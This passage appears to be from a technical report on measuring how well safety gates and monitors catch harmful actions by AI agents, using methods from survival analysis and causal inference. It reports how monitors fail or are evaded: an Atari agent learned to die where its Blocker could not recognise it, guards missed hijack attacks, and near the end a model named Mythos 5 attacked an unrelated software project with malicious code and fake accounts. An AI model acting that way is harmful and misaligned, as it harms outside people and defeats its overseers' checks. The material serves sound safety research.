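An operator given a range of 0% to 97.6% may reasonably complain that it is useless. They still have to decide whether to keep the gate, and without a better estimate they will rely on a hunch, which is also an untested assumption but one that nobody has written down. Experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues support this complaint. They trained decision systems on image and credit-card data in which some choices had no recorded outcomes. Filling the gaps with the worst possible reward generally gave poorer results than filling them with a model's predictions, because the systems avoided choices that were in fact good, just as an operator who assumed the worst about every blocked action would never unblock any.

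In the same experiments, Sachdeva and colleagues withheld some inputs from the predictive model, and every method that relied on it became substantially worse, including the doubly robust one. These estimators cannot detect that the model is wrong. More traffic can make the result more misleading, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number. A safety report might then give recall as "91%, plus or minus 1", and few readers would realise that the figure depends on a curve that nobody has observed above a score of 50.

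The method that Sachdeva and colleagues recommend avoids much of the choice. It considers only new policies that rarely pick an unsupported action, and it doesn't use a model, so withholding inputs from the model didn't affect it. D'Amour's account suggests why this restriction on policies should help. When an operator compares a new monitor with the current gate, the only unknown outcomes that matter are those of actions that the gate blocked and the new monitor would allow. Suppose the new monitor would block 50 actions that the gate allowed, 40 of which did harm, and would allow 20 that the gate blocked. If all 20 were harmful, the gate made 40 errors on these 70 actions and the new monitor would make 30. If all 20 were harmless, the gate made 60 errors and the new monitor would make 10. The operator can therefore tell that the new monitor would make fewer errors without knowing what the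 20 actions would have done.

Kleinberg and colleagues found something similar for bail. In their main simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. When they assumed that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, 58.3% of the improvement remained. Most of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, so their outcomes were on record.

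So the wide range is a better basis for a decision when every value in it leads to the same decision, which probably happens more often than the width suggests. What the operator needs to know also matters. At both ends of the range for recall, 100 harms in a million actions get through. At the low end the agent is fairly safe and the gate does little, while at the high end the agent is dangerous and the gate catches nearly everything. An operator who plans to keep the agent and the gate as they are doesn't need to know which is true, but one who plans to remove the gate or give the agent access to more systems does. For that purpose, a point estimate from an outcome model is little better than guesswork unless it is reported with its breakdown level.

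Counting all errors equally also makes little sense when some could be catastrophic. The new monitor in the example makes at least 10 fewer errors than the gate, but if one of the 20 blocked actions it would allow is the deletion of a hospital's only backup, the operator would be right to keep the gate. The operator could instead run both the gate and the new monitor, and block whatever either one flags. That would stop the 40 extra harms and add only 10 false alarms, without allowing any action whose outcome is unknown.

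## Correcting for sessions the gate cut short

The estimates in the last section treat each blocked action as one missing outcome. When harm takes several steps and a block ends the session early, the log also lacks the steps that would have followed. A gate that blocks few actions can still affect many sessions this way. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had included at least one block.

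Medical statisticians use methods called survival analysis for patients who leave a study early or are still alive when it ends.

### Time to harm

Let T be the step at which a session first causes harm, if no gate interferes. The hazard at step k is the probability of harm at that step for a session that has caused none so far:

h(k) = P( T = k | T ≥ k )

To get through k steps without harm, a session has to get through each of them in turn, so the probability of doing so is

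S(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k))

Let C be the last step the gate allows in the session. The operator sees harm only if T is no greater than C. Otherwise the session is right-censored, meaning the operator knows only that T is later than C.

Suppose an operator runs 100 sessions of at most two steps. At step one, 10 of them cause harm. The gate then stops 40 of the remaining 90, and the other 50 go on to step two, where 5 cause harm. The operator wants to know how many of the 100 would have caused harm by the end of step two if the gate had stopped none.

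The naive estimate, which counts every stopped session as harmless, is 15%. Leaving out the stopped sessions gives 15 in 60, or 25%. That overstates the risk if the gate stops sessions at random, because every session that did harm at step one stays in the data, while many that got through step one safely drop out. Bandyopadhyay, Wolfson and colleagues (2014), in *Data mining for censored time-to-event data*, had to avoid both errors when they trained a model to predict heart attacks and strokes over five years. Their data came from an American health insurer, and 71% of patients had records too short to show whether they had a heart attack or stroke in that time.

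The Kaplan-Meier estimate, published in 1958, uses each session for as long as it lasts. If nⱼ sessions reach step j and dⱼ of them cause harm there, the estimate is

S(k) = (n₁ − d₁)/n₁ × (n₂ − d₂)/n₂ × … × (nₖ − dₖ)/nₖ

Here that is 90/100 × 45/50 = 0.81, so the corrected rate of harm is 19%. The estimate assumes that the 40 stopped sessions would have done harm at step two as often as the 50 that continued, which adds 4 harms to the 15 recorded.

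Inverse probability of censoring weighting gets the same answer by a different route. Of the 90 sessions that got through step one, 50 continued, so each of those counts as 90/50 = 1.8 sessions. The 5 harms at step two become 9, and with the 10 from step one they make 19. More generally, if qⱼ is the probability that the gate stops a session just before step j, given that it is still running and given its record so far, then a session that reaches step k has the weight

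1 / [ (1 − q₂) × (1 − q₃) × … × (1 − qₖ) ]

The advantage of weights is that they can differ between sessions with different records, and that an operator can train a monitor with them. In the example, a monitor that predicts harm from the start of a session would learn from the 60 sessions with known outcomes. The 10 that did harm at step one would each have a weight of 1 and the other 50 a weight of 1.8, for a total of 100. *Empirical Risk Minimization under Random Censorship* (Ausset, Clémençon and Portier, 2019) proves that training on weighted data can be nearly as efficient as training on complete data, apart from the error in estimating the weights. In the paper's experiments, weighting did much better than ignoring the censoring, even when the weights were only moderately accurate.

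### Four different risks

The 15% is a correct estimate of a different kind of risk. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four meanings of "risk" when treatment may begin during follow-up. Its example is Dutch kidney patients who start dialysis and may later receive a transplant. The table gives the paper's estimates for a 50-year-old over ten years, next to the equivalents for the 100 sessions.

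| Question | Dialysis patient | 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before anyone intervenes | 34% | 15% |
| Harm or an intervention, whichever comes first | 95% | 55% |
| Harm with interventions as usual | 43% | 15%, if a stopped session does no more harm |
| Harm if nobody ever intervened | 59% to 62% | 19%, if the gate stops sessions regardless of risk |

A monitor needs the last figure, which is the only one that requires assumptions about what would have happened without the intervention. For these sessions, it must lie between the first two figures, so the data alone allow anything from 15% to 55%.

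### A gate that works breaks the correction

If half of the 40 stopped sessions would have caused harm, the true rate is 10 + 20 + 5 = 35%, and the corrected figure of 19% is little better than the naive one.

The correction assumes that, among sessions with the same record, being stopped is unrelated to the harm they would later have done. Operators build gates to stop sessions that are about to do harm, so this assumption is less reasonable here than for a patient whose follow-up ends because the study closed. When the record contains only the step number, the 19% estimate is right only if the gate stops harmful sessions no more often than chance would. The better the gate is, the further the estimate falls below the true figure.

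Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, show what it takes to satisfy the assumption with a language model. They study how many responses to a prompt a model can produce before the first unsafe one, such as a toxic joke. Because they can't sample forever, they set a limit for each prompt, which censors the result. They choose the limit from the prompt alone, before sampling starts, and explain that changing it in reaction to the model's responses would invalidate their guarantee. A gate, by contrast, reacts to what the agent does. Davidov and colleagues can let the sampling run because an unsafe response that only an automatic auditor reads does no harm.

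Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that an operator cannot detect the problem in the log without further assumptions. He considered an animal exposed to several possible causes of death, where dying of one hides when the others would have killed it. For an agent's session, the two competing events are causing harm and being stopped. Tsiatis showed how to construct, for any record, a model that reproduces it exactly and in which the causes are independent. The good fit of a model that assumes independence is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent.

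For the 100 sessions, the log contains 10 harms, 40 stops, 5 more harms and 45 sessions that finish safely. These counts would be the same whether the gate stops sessions at random and a tenth of those that reach step two do harm, or half of the stopped sessions were dangerous.

Tsiatis also gave an example of how large the error can be. He supposed that the probability of escaping one cause until age t and the other until age u is

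exp( −0.1t − 0.2u − δtu )

where δ measures how strongly the two are related. The true probability of escaping the first cause until age 5, if it were the only one, is 61% whatever the value of δ. An analyst who assumes independence would calculate 47% if δ is 0.02 and 17% if it is 0.1. In this example the assumption makes the risk look too high, because animals that would escape one cause for a long time tend to die early of the other. A good gate causes the opposite error, since it removes the sessions that would have done harm soonest.

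Later work avoids the theorem by assuming more. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that recorded characteristics of each case can make the risks identifiable if they affect survival times in one of two standard mathematical forms. That seems a lot to assume about an AI agent. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) makes no such assumption about how the two events depend on each other. It shows that a model in which the recorded characteristics affect risk only through a single weighted sum is robust to dependent censoring of an unknown form. An operator might learn from such a model which characteristics matter most, but not how high the risk is.

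### Recording everything the gate saw

van Geloven and colleagues point out that although nobody can test the assumption on the data, the people who made the treatment decisions can say what they based them on. For an automatic gate, a log of everything it used at every step serves the same purpose. The assumption then holds, as it does for single actions, however good the gate is.

Suppose the log shows that 44 of the 90 sessions that got through step one had opened a credentials file. The gate stopped 40 of these, and 2 of the 4 that continued did harm. The 46 sessions that hadn't opened the file all continued, and 3 did harm. The totals are the same as before, but now each of the 4 sessions has a weight of 44/4 = 11, and the rest have a weight of 1. The estimate is 10 + 2 × 11 + 3 = 35%, which is the true rate. But the estimate is fragile. If only one of the 4 sessions had done harm, it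 would have been 24%, and if three had, it would have been 46%.

A record of how the session began would not be enough here, because the gate acted on something that happened at step one. An analyst correcting for the gate's decisions doesn't need a log of what the gate ignored. Auto mode's classifier, for example, doesn't read the agent's prose or the results of its tool calls, so the analyst can correct for its decisions without them. But a user who closes a session because they dislike the agent's prose also censors it, and the classifier's inputs don't include that reason.

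Liver transplants are a practical example. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, ranks patients by MELD, a score based on blood tests that predicts death within 90 days. High scorers tend to get livers, so we can't observe whether they would have died waiting. In *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*, de Ferrante, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in data on 13,274 patients by weighting patients by the inverse of the probability that they were still on the waiting list. The estimated risk of death rose from 54% to 65% for a score of 30, and from 10% to 12% for a score of 20. The ranking of patients barely changed, but the higher estimates would still affect a gate with a fixed risk threshold.

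The correction is possible because livers are scarce, so even the patients with the highest priority often went without a transplant, which left outcomes to weight. Of the scores between 36 and 40 in the data, 48% were followed by a transplant within 90 days and 47% by death or removal from the list as too ill. A gate can block any number of sessions, so it may leave no outcomes to weight among the sessions with the highest scores.

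With a fixed threshold, the gate in the example would stop all 44 sessions that had opened the file. The weight would be 44/0, which is undefined, and a complete log of the gate's inputs would not help. There would be 13 known harms and 44 unknown outcomes, so the true rate could be anything from 13% to 57%. Ausset and colleagues avoid this by restricting their analysis to cases where the chance of remaining uncensored stays well above zero. van Geloven and colleagues suggest predicting over a shorter period, which for an agent might mean the first five steps instead of the whole session. Both approaches are sensible in medicine, but here either would exclude the part of the session that the gate rated most risky.

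### When the session continues after a block

Most gates now let the agent continue after a block, so the log contains later actions. But the agent chose these actions in response to the block, so they are not a sample of what it would have done without a gate.

The simplest solution is to treat a session as ending at its first block, which Keogh and van Geloven (2023) call artificial censoring in *Prediction under interventions*. To test predictions of what happens to untreated patients, they end each patient's follow-up when treatment starts, then weight those still untreated by the inverse of their probability of remaining untreated. Applied to a gate, this would test a monitor's predictions of harm in sessions that are never blocked.

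Testing the monitor only on sessions that had no blocks, without weights, can give misleading results. In simulations by Keogh and van Geloven, the equivalent shortcut made a model look better than it was at ranking untreated patients, and made well-calibrated predictions look wrong. When they deliberately violated the weighting method's assumptions, the weighted estimates were also biased, but less so than the shortcut's in 58 of 64 comparisons. This is a reason to use weights even when the assumptions are doubtful, as long as some sessions of each kind continue unblocked.

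Artificial censoring discards everything after the first block. Methods for sequential treatments can use more of the data, but they must handle what *gfoRmula*, a guide to software for these methods, calls treatment-confounder feedback. The agent's second action depends on the gate's first verdict and influences both the second verdict and the harm. An ordinary regression that omits the second action compares sessions that differ in how dangerous they had become, while one that includes it misses the part of the first verdict's effect that came from changing that action.

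Suppose that in each of 1,000 sessions the agent first asks to open a credentials file, and the gate randomly allows 200 of these requests and blocks the other 800. The agent then tries to upload data in 60 of the 200 sessions where the request was allowed, but in only 40 of the 800 where it was blocked. The gate allows each attempted upload with a probability of 50%. Half of the attempted uploads would do harm if allowed, and nothing else the agent does is harmful.

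Without a gate, 30% of sessions would reach an upload and 15% would do harm. An analyst who pools all the second actions finds 100 attempted uploads in 1,000 sessions and estimates 5%. The g-formula, a standard method for sequential treatments, avoids this mistake by following only the path on which the gate allows everything:

P(harm if never blocked) = Σ P( a | first action allowed ) × P( harm | a, both actions allowed )

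The sum runs over every second action a that the agent might take. Only uploads matter here, so the sum is 30% × 50% = 15%. Weighting gives the same answer. Of the 60 uploads that followed an allowed request, 30 run and 15 of those do harm. Each of those 15 sessions had a 20% × 50% = 10% chance of being allowed twice, so it counts as 10 sessions. That gives 150 harms in 1,000 sessions, or 15%.

*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2018) uses such weights to build a model that predicts risk from what is known at the start. Its example is heart disease in patients who may begin taking statins later. An operator could similarly train a monitor to score a session's opening steps by the harm that would follow if the gate never cut the session short.

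All these methods need a record, at every step, of whatever influenced both the verdict and the harm. They also need consistency, which could fail if the agent behaves differently because it knows there is a gate. An agent that relies on the gate to catch its mistakes might be more careful without one. The estimate would then describe how the agent behaves when it wrongly expects the gate to stop it.

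The g-formula also requires a model of what happens next at each step. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* notes that this gets difficult when each step involves several measurements of different kinds. An agent's next step might be any of a huge number of commands. Weighting needs only the probability of each verdict, but the weights multiply from step to step. If a harmful plan needs three actions that the gate allows 5% of the time each, only one such session in 8,000 runs to the end, and it counts as 8,000 sessions. If the gate always blocks at least one of the three, no such session runs to the end.

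## Judging the blocked action instead of its outcome

A competent judge may be able to tell whether a blocked command was dangerous without knowing what would have followed. For example, a judge can see that deleting a hospital's only backup is dangerous even if the deletion never happens. If so, the judge can supply the labels missing from the gate's log, and the operator can train and test the monitor on them.

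### What a verdict measures

A verdict label is a person's or model's answer to a fixed question about an action, given without seeing its outcome. For example, in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, annotators see only what a monitor would see, which is the user's original instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action. They label an action "allowed" if it is an appropriate next step, "unrelated" if it doesn't advance the task but creates no material risk, and "unsafe" if it would cause or enable a consequential side effect that the task doesn't require.

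A judge can label blocked and allowed actions alike, so verdict labels needn't be selective. What they measure is less clear, because "dangerous" can mean that an action would do harm if it ran, that it breaks a rule, or that the user never authorised it. Suppose a company's only rule forbids pushing code straight to the main branch:

| Action | Harm if executed | Breaks a rule | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
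| Deleting a database at the user's request, when customers still need it | Yes | No | No |
| Pushing a correct fix straight to the main branch at the user's request | No | Yes | No |
| Guessing which computing job the user wants cancelled, and guessing right | No | No | Yes |

Of the three columns, only harm depends on Y(allow), the outcome if the action is allowed, which can't be observed when the action is blocked. The other two can be filled in before anything runs, by checking the action against the company's rules and the user's instructions. An operator who cares only about those two has no missing outcomes, which is a real advantage, but a monitor trained on them can miss harm such as the deleted database.

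Monitors built to detect one property tend to be poor at detecting another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect harmful content, as a judge of agents' actions. It flagged 85% of curated violations but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of instructions planted to hijack agents, with a similar rate of false alarms. Ahad and colleagues found that suspicion is also a poor indicator that an action is unauthorised. Their monitors scored how far outside text had influenced an action. At a threshold that flagged no harmless authorised actions, they missed 62.5% of unauthorised actions with one model and 75% with another.

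Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to consider all three targets by judging an action's real-world impact, checking it against more than twenty block rules and deciding whether the user authorised it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A single "dangerous" label would not show which judgement was wrong. When Anthropic later had a model re-grade flagged sessions, it asked the model to score the severity of the harm separately from how explicitly the user had requested the action.

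*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) adds asking a human as a third verdict alongside "execute" and "refuse". Its criteria for asking include an unclear chain of authorisation and an irreversible effect. If the user reads the question, their answer can settle whether they authorised the action without the action having to run.

### Learning from a human who blocks

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train game-playing agents without any catastrophes, which they defined as actions the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. One of the researchers acted as overseer and watched an agent learn a slowed-down Atari game for 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions.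 They set its threshold to catch every catastrophe if possible, accepting some false alarms, and had it replace the overseer for the next 12 to 24 hours.

A catastrophe meant moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Pong, it even prevented catastrophes by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing them.

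In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An agent that dies at the right moment can repeat part of the first level and earn more points, so training rewarded any death that the Blocker failed to recognise. An early version of the Blocker worked well until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001.

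For comparison, the researchers stopped blocking another agent after the human phase and gave it large penalties for catastrophes instead. It kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, the agent seems to have forgotten what it had learned, since its attempts became much rarer when the researchers froze its learning. A Blocker therefore has to stay in place even after the agent appears to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

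The paper estimates the human labour as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one catastrophe in every 166 observations. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 would have shown one, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall off, the estimate is at least a year.

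In the running example, 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per action, finding 120 harmful ones in ordinary traffic takes 1,000 hours. Among blocked actions, 22.5% are harmful, so finding 120 takes about four and a half hours. The gate makes labelling much faster, but only for dangers the monitor already detects.

Atari was also an easy test in two respects. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the overseer just had to notice when one was imminent. But an agent that opens a file of credentials may be several steps from any harm. And because losing a life in a video game hurts nobody, the researchers could count the deaths that the Blocker missed, which nobody can do with real catastrophes.

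### Asking which of two cases is worse

A reviewer may be unable to say whether an action has a 5% or a 25% chance of doing harm, yet find it obvious that it is worse than another action. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, used such comparisons to build a severity score for intensive care. To avoid the false zeros that early treatment leaves in records of deaths, they train on pairs of patient states. If state i is worse than state j, the score g incurs a penalty of

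max( 0, 1 − (g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)) )

which is zero once the worse state scores at least one point higher. Another penalty discourages sudden jumps in a patient's score, since sepsis, the condition they studied, develops gradually.

They demonstrate the advantage with an invented disease called SyntheticFlu. Half the patients tend to develop a rising temperature and the other half a rising white blood cell count. Each measurement has ten levels, and a patient who reaches the tenth dies. Doctors may treat patients at levels six to nine, and treatment returns them to a harmless level. The table shows the AUC of two scores for predicting deaths, with the chance of treatment at each step set to either zero or 30%.

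| Patients treated in training data | Patients treated in test data | Score trained on deaths | Score trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| High temperature | None | 0.769 | 0.973 |
| High temperature | High white cell count | 0.510 | 0.978 |

In the last row, the score trained on deaths rates a high temperature as relatively safe, because doctors treated patients with high temperatures in the training data. In the test data, they treat patients with high white cell counts instead, so many of the patients who die have a high temperature, and the score does no better than guessing.

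The comparisons in this experiment were always correct, because a rule generated them from the same two measurements that determine death. For the real sepsis data, Dyagilev and Saria took comparisons from a clinical guideline rather than from clinicians. Their results are good evidence that correct comparisons protect a score from changes in treatment, but don't show how often experts' comparisons are correct.

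An operator could use comparisons to keep risky credential searches ranked above routine file edits, however many of those searches the gate blocks. But the operator couldn't tell from a ranking where to put the threshold or how many of the 4,000 blocked actions were harmful, so they still couldn't calculate precision or recall.

### Trusting experts where they agree

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method based on the assumption that experts are right when they agree. The method labels a case with the experts' decision if almost all experts would decide the same way, and with the recorded outcome otherwise.

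Usually only one expert has seen each case, so the researchers have to infer whether experts would agree. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases it predicts with, for instance, at least 95% confidence. They then calculate how much each prediction would change if a given expert's decisions counted for slightly more, and discard cases where one or a few experts dominate the prediction. An automatic gate's decisions would fail this check because they all come from a single source, even though they are highly predictable.

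If experts relied on information missing from the log, such as a conversation at lunch, a model couldn't predict their decisions with near certainty, so the method would exclude most of those cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts. A model trained only on hospital admissions had an AUC of 0.796 for identifying patients who needed priority. Adding the experts' agreed decisions raised it to about 0.86. Adding them helped even when the experts were wrong so often on other cases that a model imitating all their decisions had an AUC of only 0.43.

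In another simulation, every expert turned away every woman. The method treated this shared prejudice as knowledge, and the AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.602. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from data on decisions whether experts agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

*AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for monitoring agents, uses four models from different developers to label each session as safe or unsafe. The majority decides, and people settle ties. If three models make the same mistake, the wrong label is accepted without requiring human review. Even when people review the labels, their agreement may mean little. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), an annotator agreed with a model's labels on all 30 items in one round, but could see those labels while choosing.

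### Counting attempts

Blocked attempts are evidence about both the agent and the monitor. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open models a simulated bank account and forbade them to transfer more than $1,000 at once or to split a larger payment to get around the limit. The requests were ordinary tasks that weren't designed to trick the agent. The study measured rule violations, so no judge had to estimate harm.

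In one set of runs, the system blocked forbidden transfers and counted the attempts. In another, it let them through and counted the completed violations. On requests that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%.

The 41% comes from runs in which the system let violations through, so the gap can't be the share of attempts that the block stopped, although Yu and colleagues interpret it as unsafe attempts that enforcement suppressed. The agent also behaved differently depending on whether the block was on. In one example, it tried to transfer $2,000 with the block on, but made two forbidden transfers of $1,000 with it off. Attempts recorded with the block on may therefore differ from what the agent would do without it.

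The blocked runs alone are more informative. If the block caught every forbidden transfer, as the experiment assumes, a record of outcomes would show no violations, even though the agent attempted one in 82% of cases. The experiment used old models and only one kind of task, so the 82% is weak evidence about current agents.

Counting attempts would also help the operator in the running example, who has recorded harm from only 1 of every 10,000 executed actions. Adding all 4,000 blocked attempts to the 100 known harms gives 41 per 10,000 actions, about four times the true rate of 10, because most of the blocked actions were harmless. The operator needs accurate verdicts on the blocked actions to find the true rate.

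### Learning from users' reports

Users already supply some verdicts when they complain that a gate was wrong. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to improve a guard from such reports without retraining it. A language model turns the reports into general rules, for example that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential roles. The guard uses the relevant rules when it judges a new case. When similar reports conflict, the system adds narrower rules to distinguish the cases.

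A few mistaken reports could produce a bad general rule, so LiSA requires evidence before using one. If s reports support a rule and c contradict it, LiSA represents the probability that the rule is right by the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

and uses the rule only if the distribution's 5th percentile is at least 0.55. Four supporting reports are too few, but five are enough if none contradicts them. With one contradiction, the rule needs about seven.

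Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three benchmarks covering privacy and harmful agent behaviour. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When they reversed a random 20% of the reported labels, the average was still 0.917, compared with 0.854 when LiSA used general rules without requiring evidence.

These reports were simulated and covered every case that the guard got wrong. Real users notice a needless block immediately but may never notice a dangerous action that the gate allowed, so their reports will tend to make the gate more permissive. LiSA can require more evidence for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them, although Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown how well this works. For catastrophes, the requirement would have to be very strict. Raising the 5th percentile to 0.99 takes 298 reports without a contradiction,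 and raising it to 0.999 takes nearly 3,000.

Users are also better judges of some targets than others. They know whether they meant to authorise an action, but they may not know that it would break another team's system.

### The judge's blind spots

A monitor trained on verdicts learns the judge's mistakes, and testing it against more verdicts from the same judge won't reveal them. People who approve an agent's actions as they work can be very poor judges. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Training a monitor on such approvals would teach it that most dangerous commands are safe.

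The results also suggest that people and the classifier have trouble recognizing some of the same dangerous commands. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, testers refused only 6 (about 5%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16.

These testers were trying to finish a task. A reviewer who labels actions afterwards has more time and can look things up, which should help with some common errors. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard model that checks each action before it runs. Its error analysis found that the model can give too much weight to a sensitive tool or suspicious context, and too little to whether the action was authorised and what it does. A careful reviewer can check both. The 20 minutes spent correcting labels in Road Runner also suggest that a little careful review can help a lot, though the agent still found deaths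 that the corrected Blocker missed.

### Reviewing blocked actions more than allowed ones

Reviewers have good reason to concentrate on blocked actions, since harmful actions are much more common among them. But reviewers who see only blocked actions will never find the dangerous ones that the monitor allows. Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping have a similar bias, because they come from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later.

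Reviewing a random sample of allowed actions is not very effective. Only 100 of the 996,000 allowed actions in the running example are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 to find one. False alarms would also far outnumber real cases. Suppose a judge recognises every harmful action but wrongly labels 1% of harmless ones as dangerous. Among the allowed actions, it would label about 10,000 harmless ones as dangerous, along with the 100 harmful ones. Measured against the judge's labels, the gate's recall would appear to be less than 9%, when it is really 90%.

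The operator can avoid this by using outcomes for the allowed actions and the judge's verdicts only for the blocked ones. Estimated recall is then fairly insensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses half of the 900 harmful blocked actions and makes no other errors, estimated recall is 82%. If it identifies all 900 but also labels 30% of the harmless blocked actions as harmful, estimated recall is 95%. Estimated precision is much more sensitive. It is 11% in the first case and 46% in the second, while the true figure is 22.5%. This approach also assumes that harm from allowed actions comes to light. If nobody has noticed a leaked key, for example, only a reviewer who looks at allowed actions might find it.

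### Judges who never see outcomes

Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they soon find out whether it rained. A judge of blocked actions never gets this feedback. Someone could estimate for years that a certain kind of blocked action has a 25% chance of doing harm, when the true figure is 2% or 60%, and the log would contain no evidence of the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out more generally that nobody can assess the accuracy of people or machines where outcomes are missing. Feedback from allowed actions can even make the judge's estimates worse, as it did for the monitor retrained on the credential searches that ran.

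One reply is that people can understand a danger without having seen it happen. Saunders and colleagues point out that chemists know to avoid certain chemicals even if no human has ever been exposed to them. Software is often easier to reason about than chemistry, because a reviewer can read what a command does, check whether a database has a backup and find out whether a code repository is public. Verdicts should be most reliable when the harm follows directly from such facts, and are much less reliable when it depends on what the agent would have done next or on whether a stranger would have found and used a leaked password.

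Blocking the right actions also doesn't require exact probabilities. A judge who gives every catastrophic action a high score is useful even if those scores are far too high, as long as the gate doesn't block too much harmless work. Calibration matters more when the operator weighs the harm a gate prevents against the work it interrupts. The operator needs only a verdict to justify blocking the deletion of a hospital's only backup, but can't use an uncalibrated judge to establish whether the gate's 4,000 blocks prevented 900 harms or 300.

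## Playing blocked actions out in simulation

When a safeguard blocks an agent from reading a password, a judge of the blocked action may not know what the agent would have done with it. An operator can find out by letting the agent read the password in a copy of the system, where its actions can't affect the real one. With a good enough copy, the operator could learn the outcome of every blocked action without allowing any of them on the real system.

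### From the block to an end state

When the gate blocks an action, the operator saves the state of the session, including the files, databases and running processes the agent can reach and everything it has read and written. The operator restores this state in an isolated copy and executes the blocked action there. The agent sees the result of its action instead of the real denial, and continues with the gate switched off until it finishes or runs out of steps. The operator then checks the final state for harm, for instance by looking for customer data anywhere outsiders could have read it.

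The check has to rely on what the agent did rather than what it wrote. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026), a benchmark of long simulated tasks, scores agents this way. A run counts as unsafe if the agent shares a restricted file, even if its reply sounds cautious. A claim to have shared the file doesn't count if the environment has no record of it.

It is worth running a second branch from the same saved state, in which the action stays blocked. Subtracting this branch's rate of harm from the first branch's gives the harm the block itself prevented, accounting for agents that cause the same harm another way.

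### What each kind of copy gets wrong

The most faithful copy is an exact replay, which requires a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The operator can then rebuild any earlier state by repeating the recorded actions from the start. Few real systems work like this, since other people change a shared server while the agent is using it and a website may look different an hour later. The agent is also partly random, so even an exact replay gives only one sample of what it might have done next.

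More often, the operator will copy its own machines and replace outside services with imitations, such as a payment system that approves every card or a mail server that delivers nothing. The simulation's errors then come from the imitations. A fake software registry may accept an upload that the real one would reject, or lack the flaw that an attack would have exploited. Since nobody reads the mail, the operator can't learn whether a colleague would have clicked on a link in a message.

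A language model can also stand in for the tools by reading the agent's commands and writing plausible output. This can cover almost any action, including an attack on strangers' computers, because it doesn't need a working system. The method can show what the agent would try next, but whether the attack succeeds is the model's prediction, so the recorded harm is closer to a verdict label than to an outcome label.

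*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used invented responses to study a real incident. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The researchers gave the model a summary of its work up to just before the submission, and let it continue from there for up to 50 turns. To the summary they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person.

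After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. Yet with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An operator therefore can't replace a simulation by asking the agent what it would have done.

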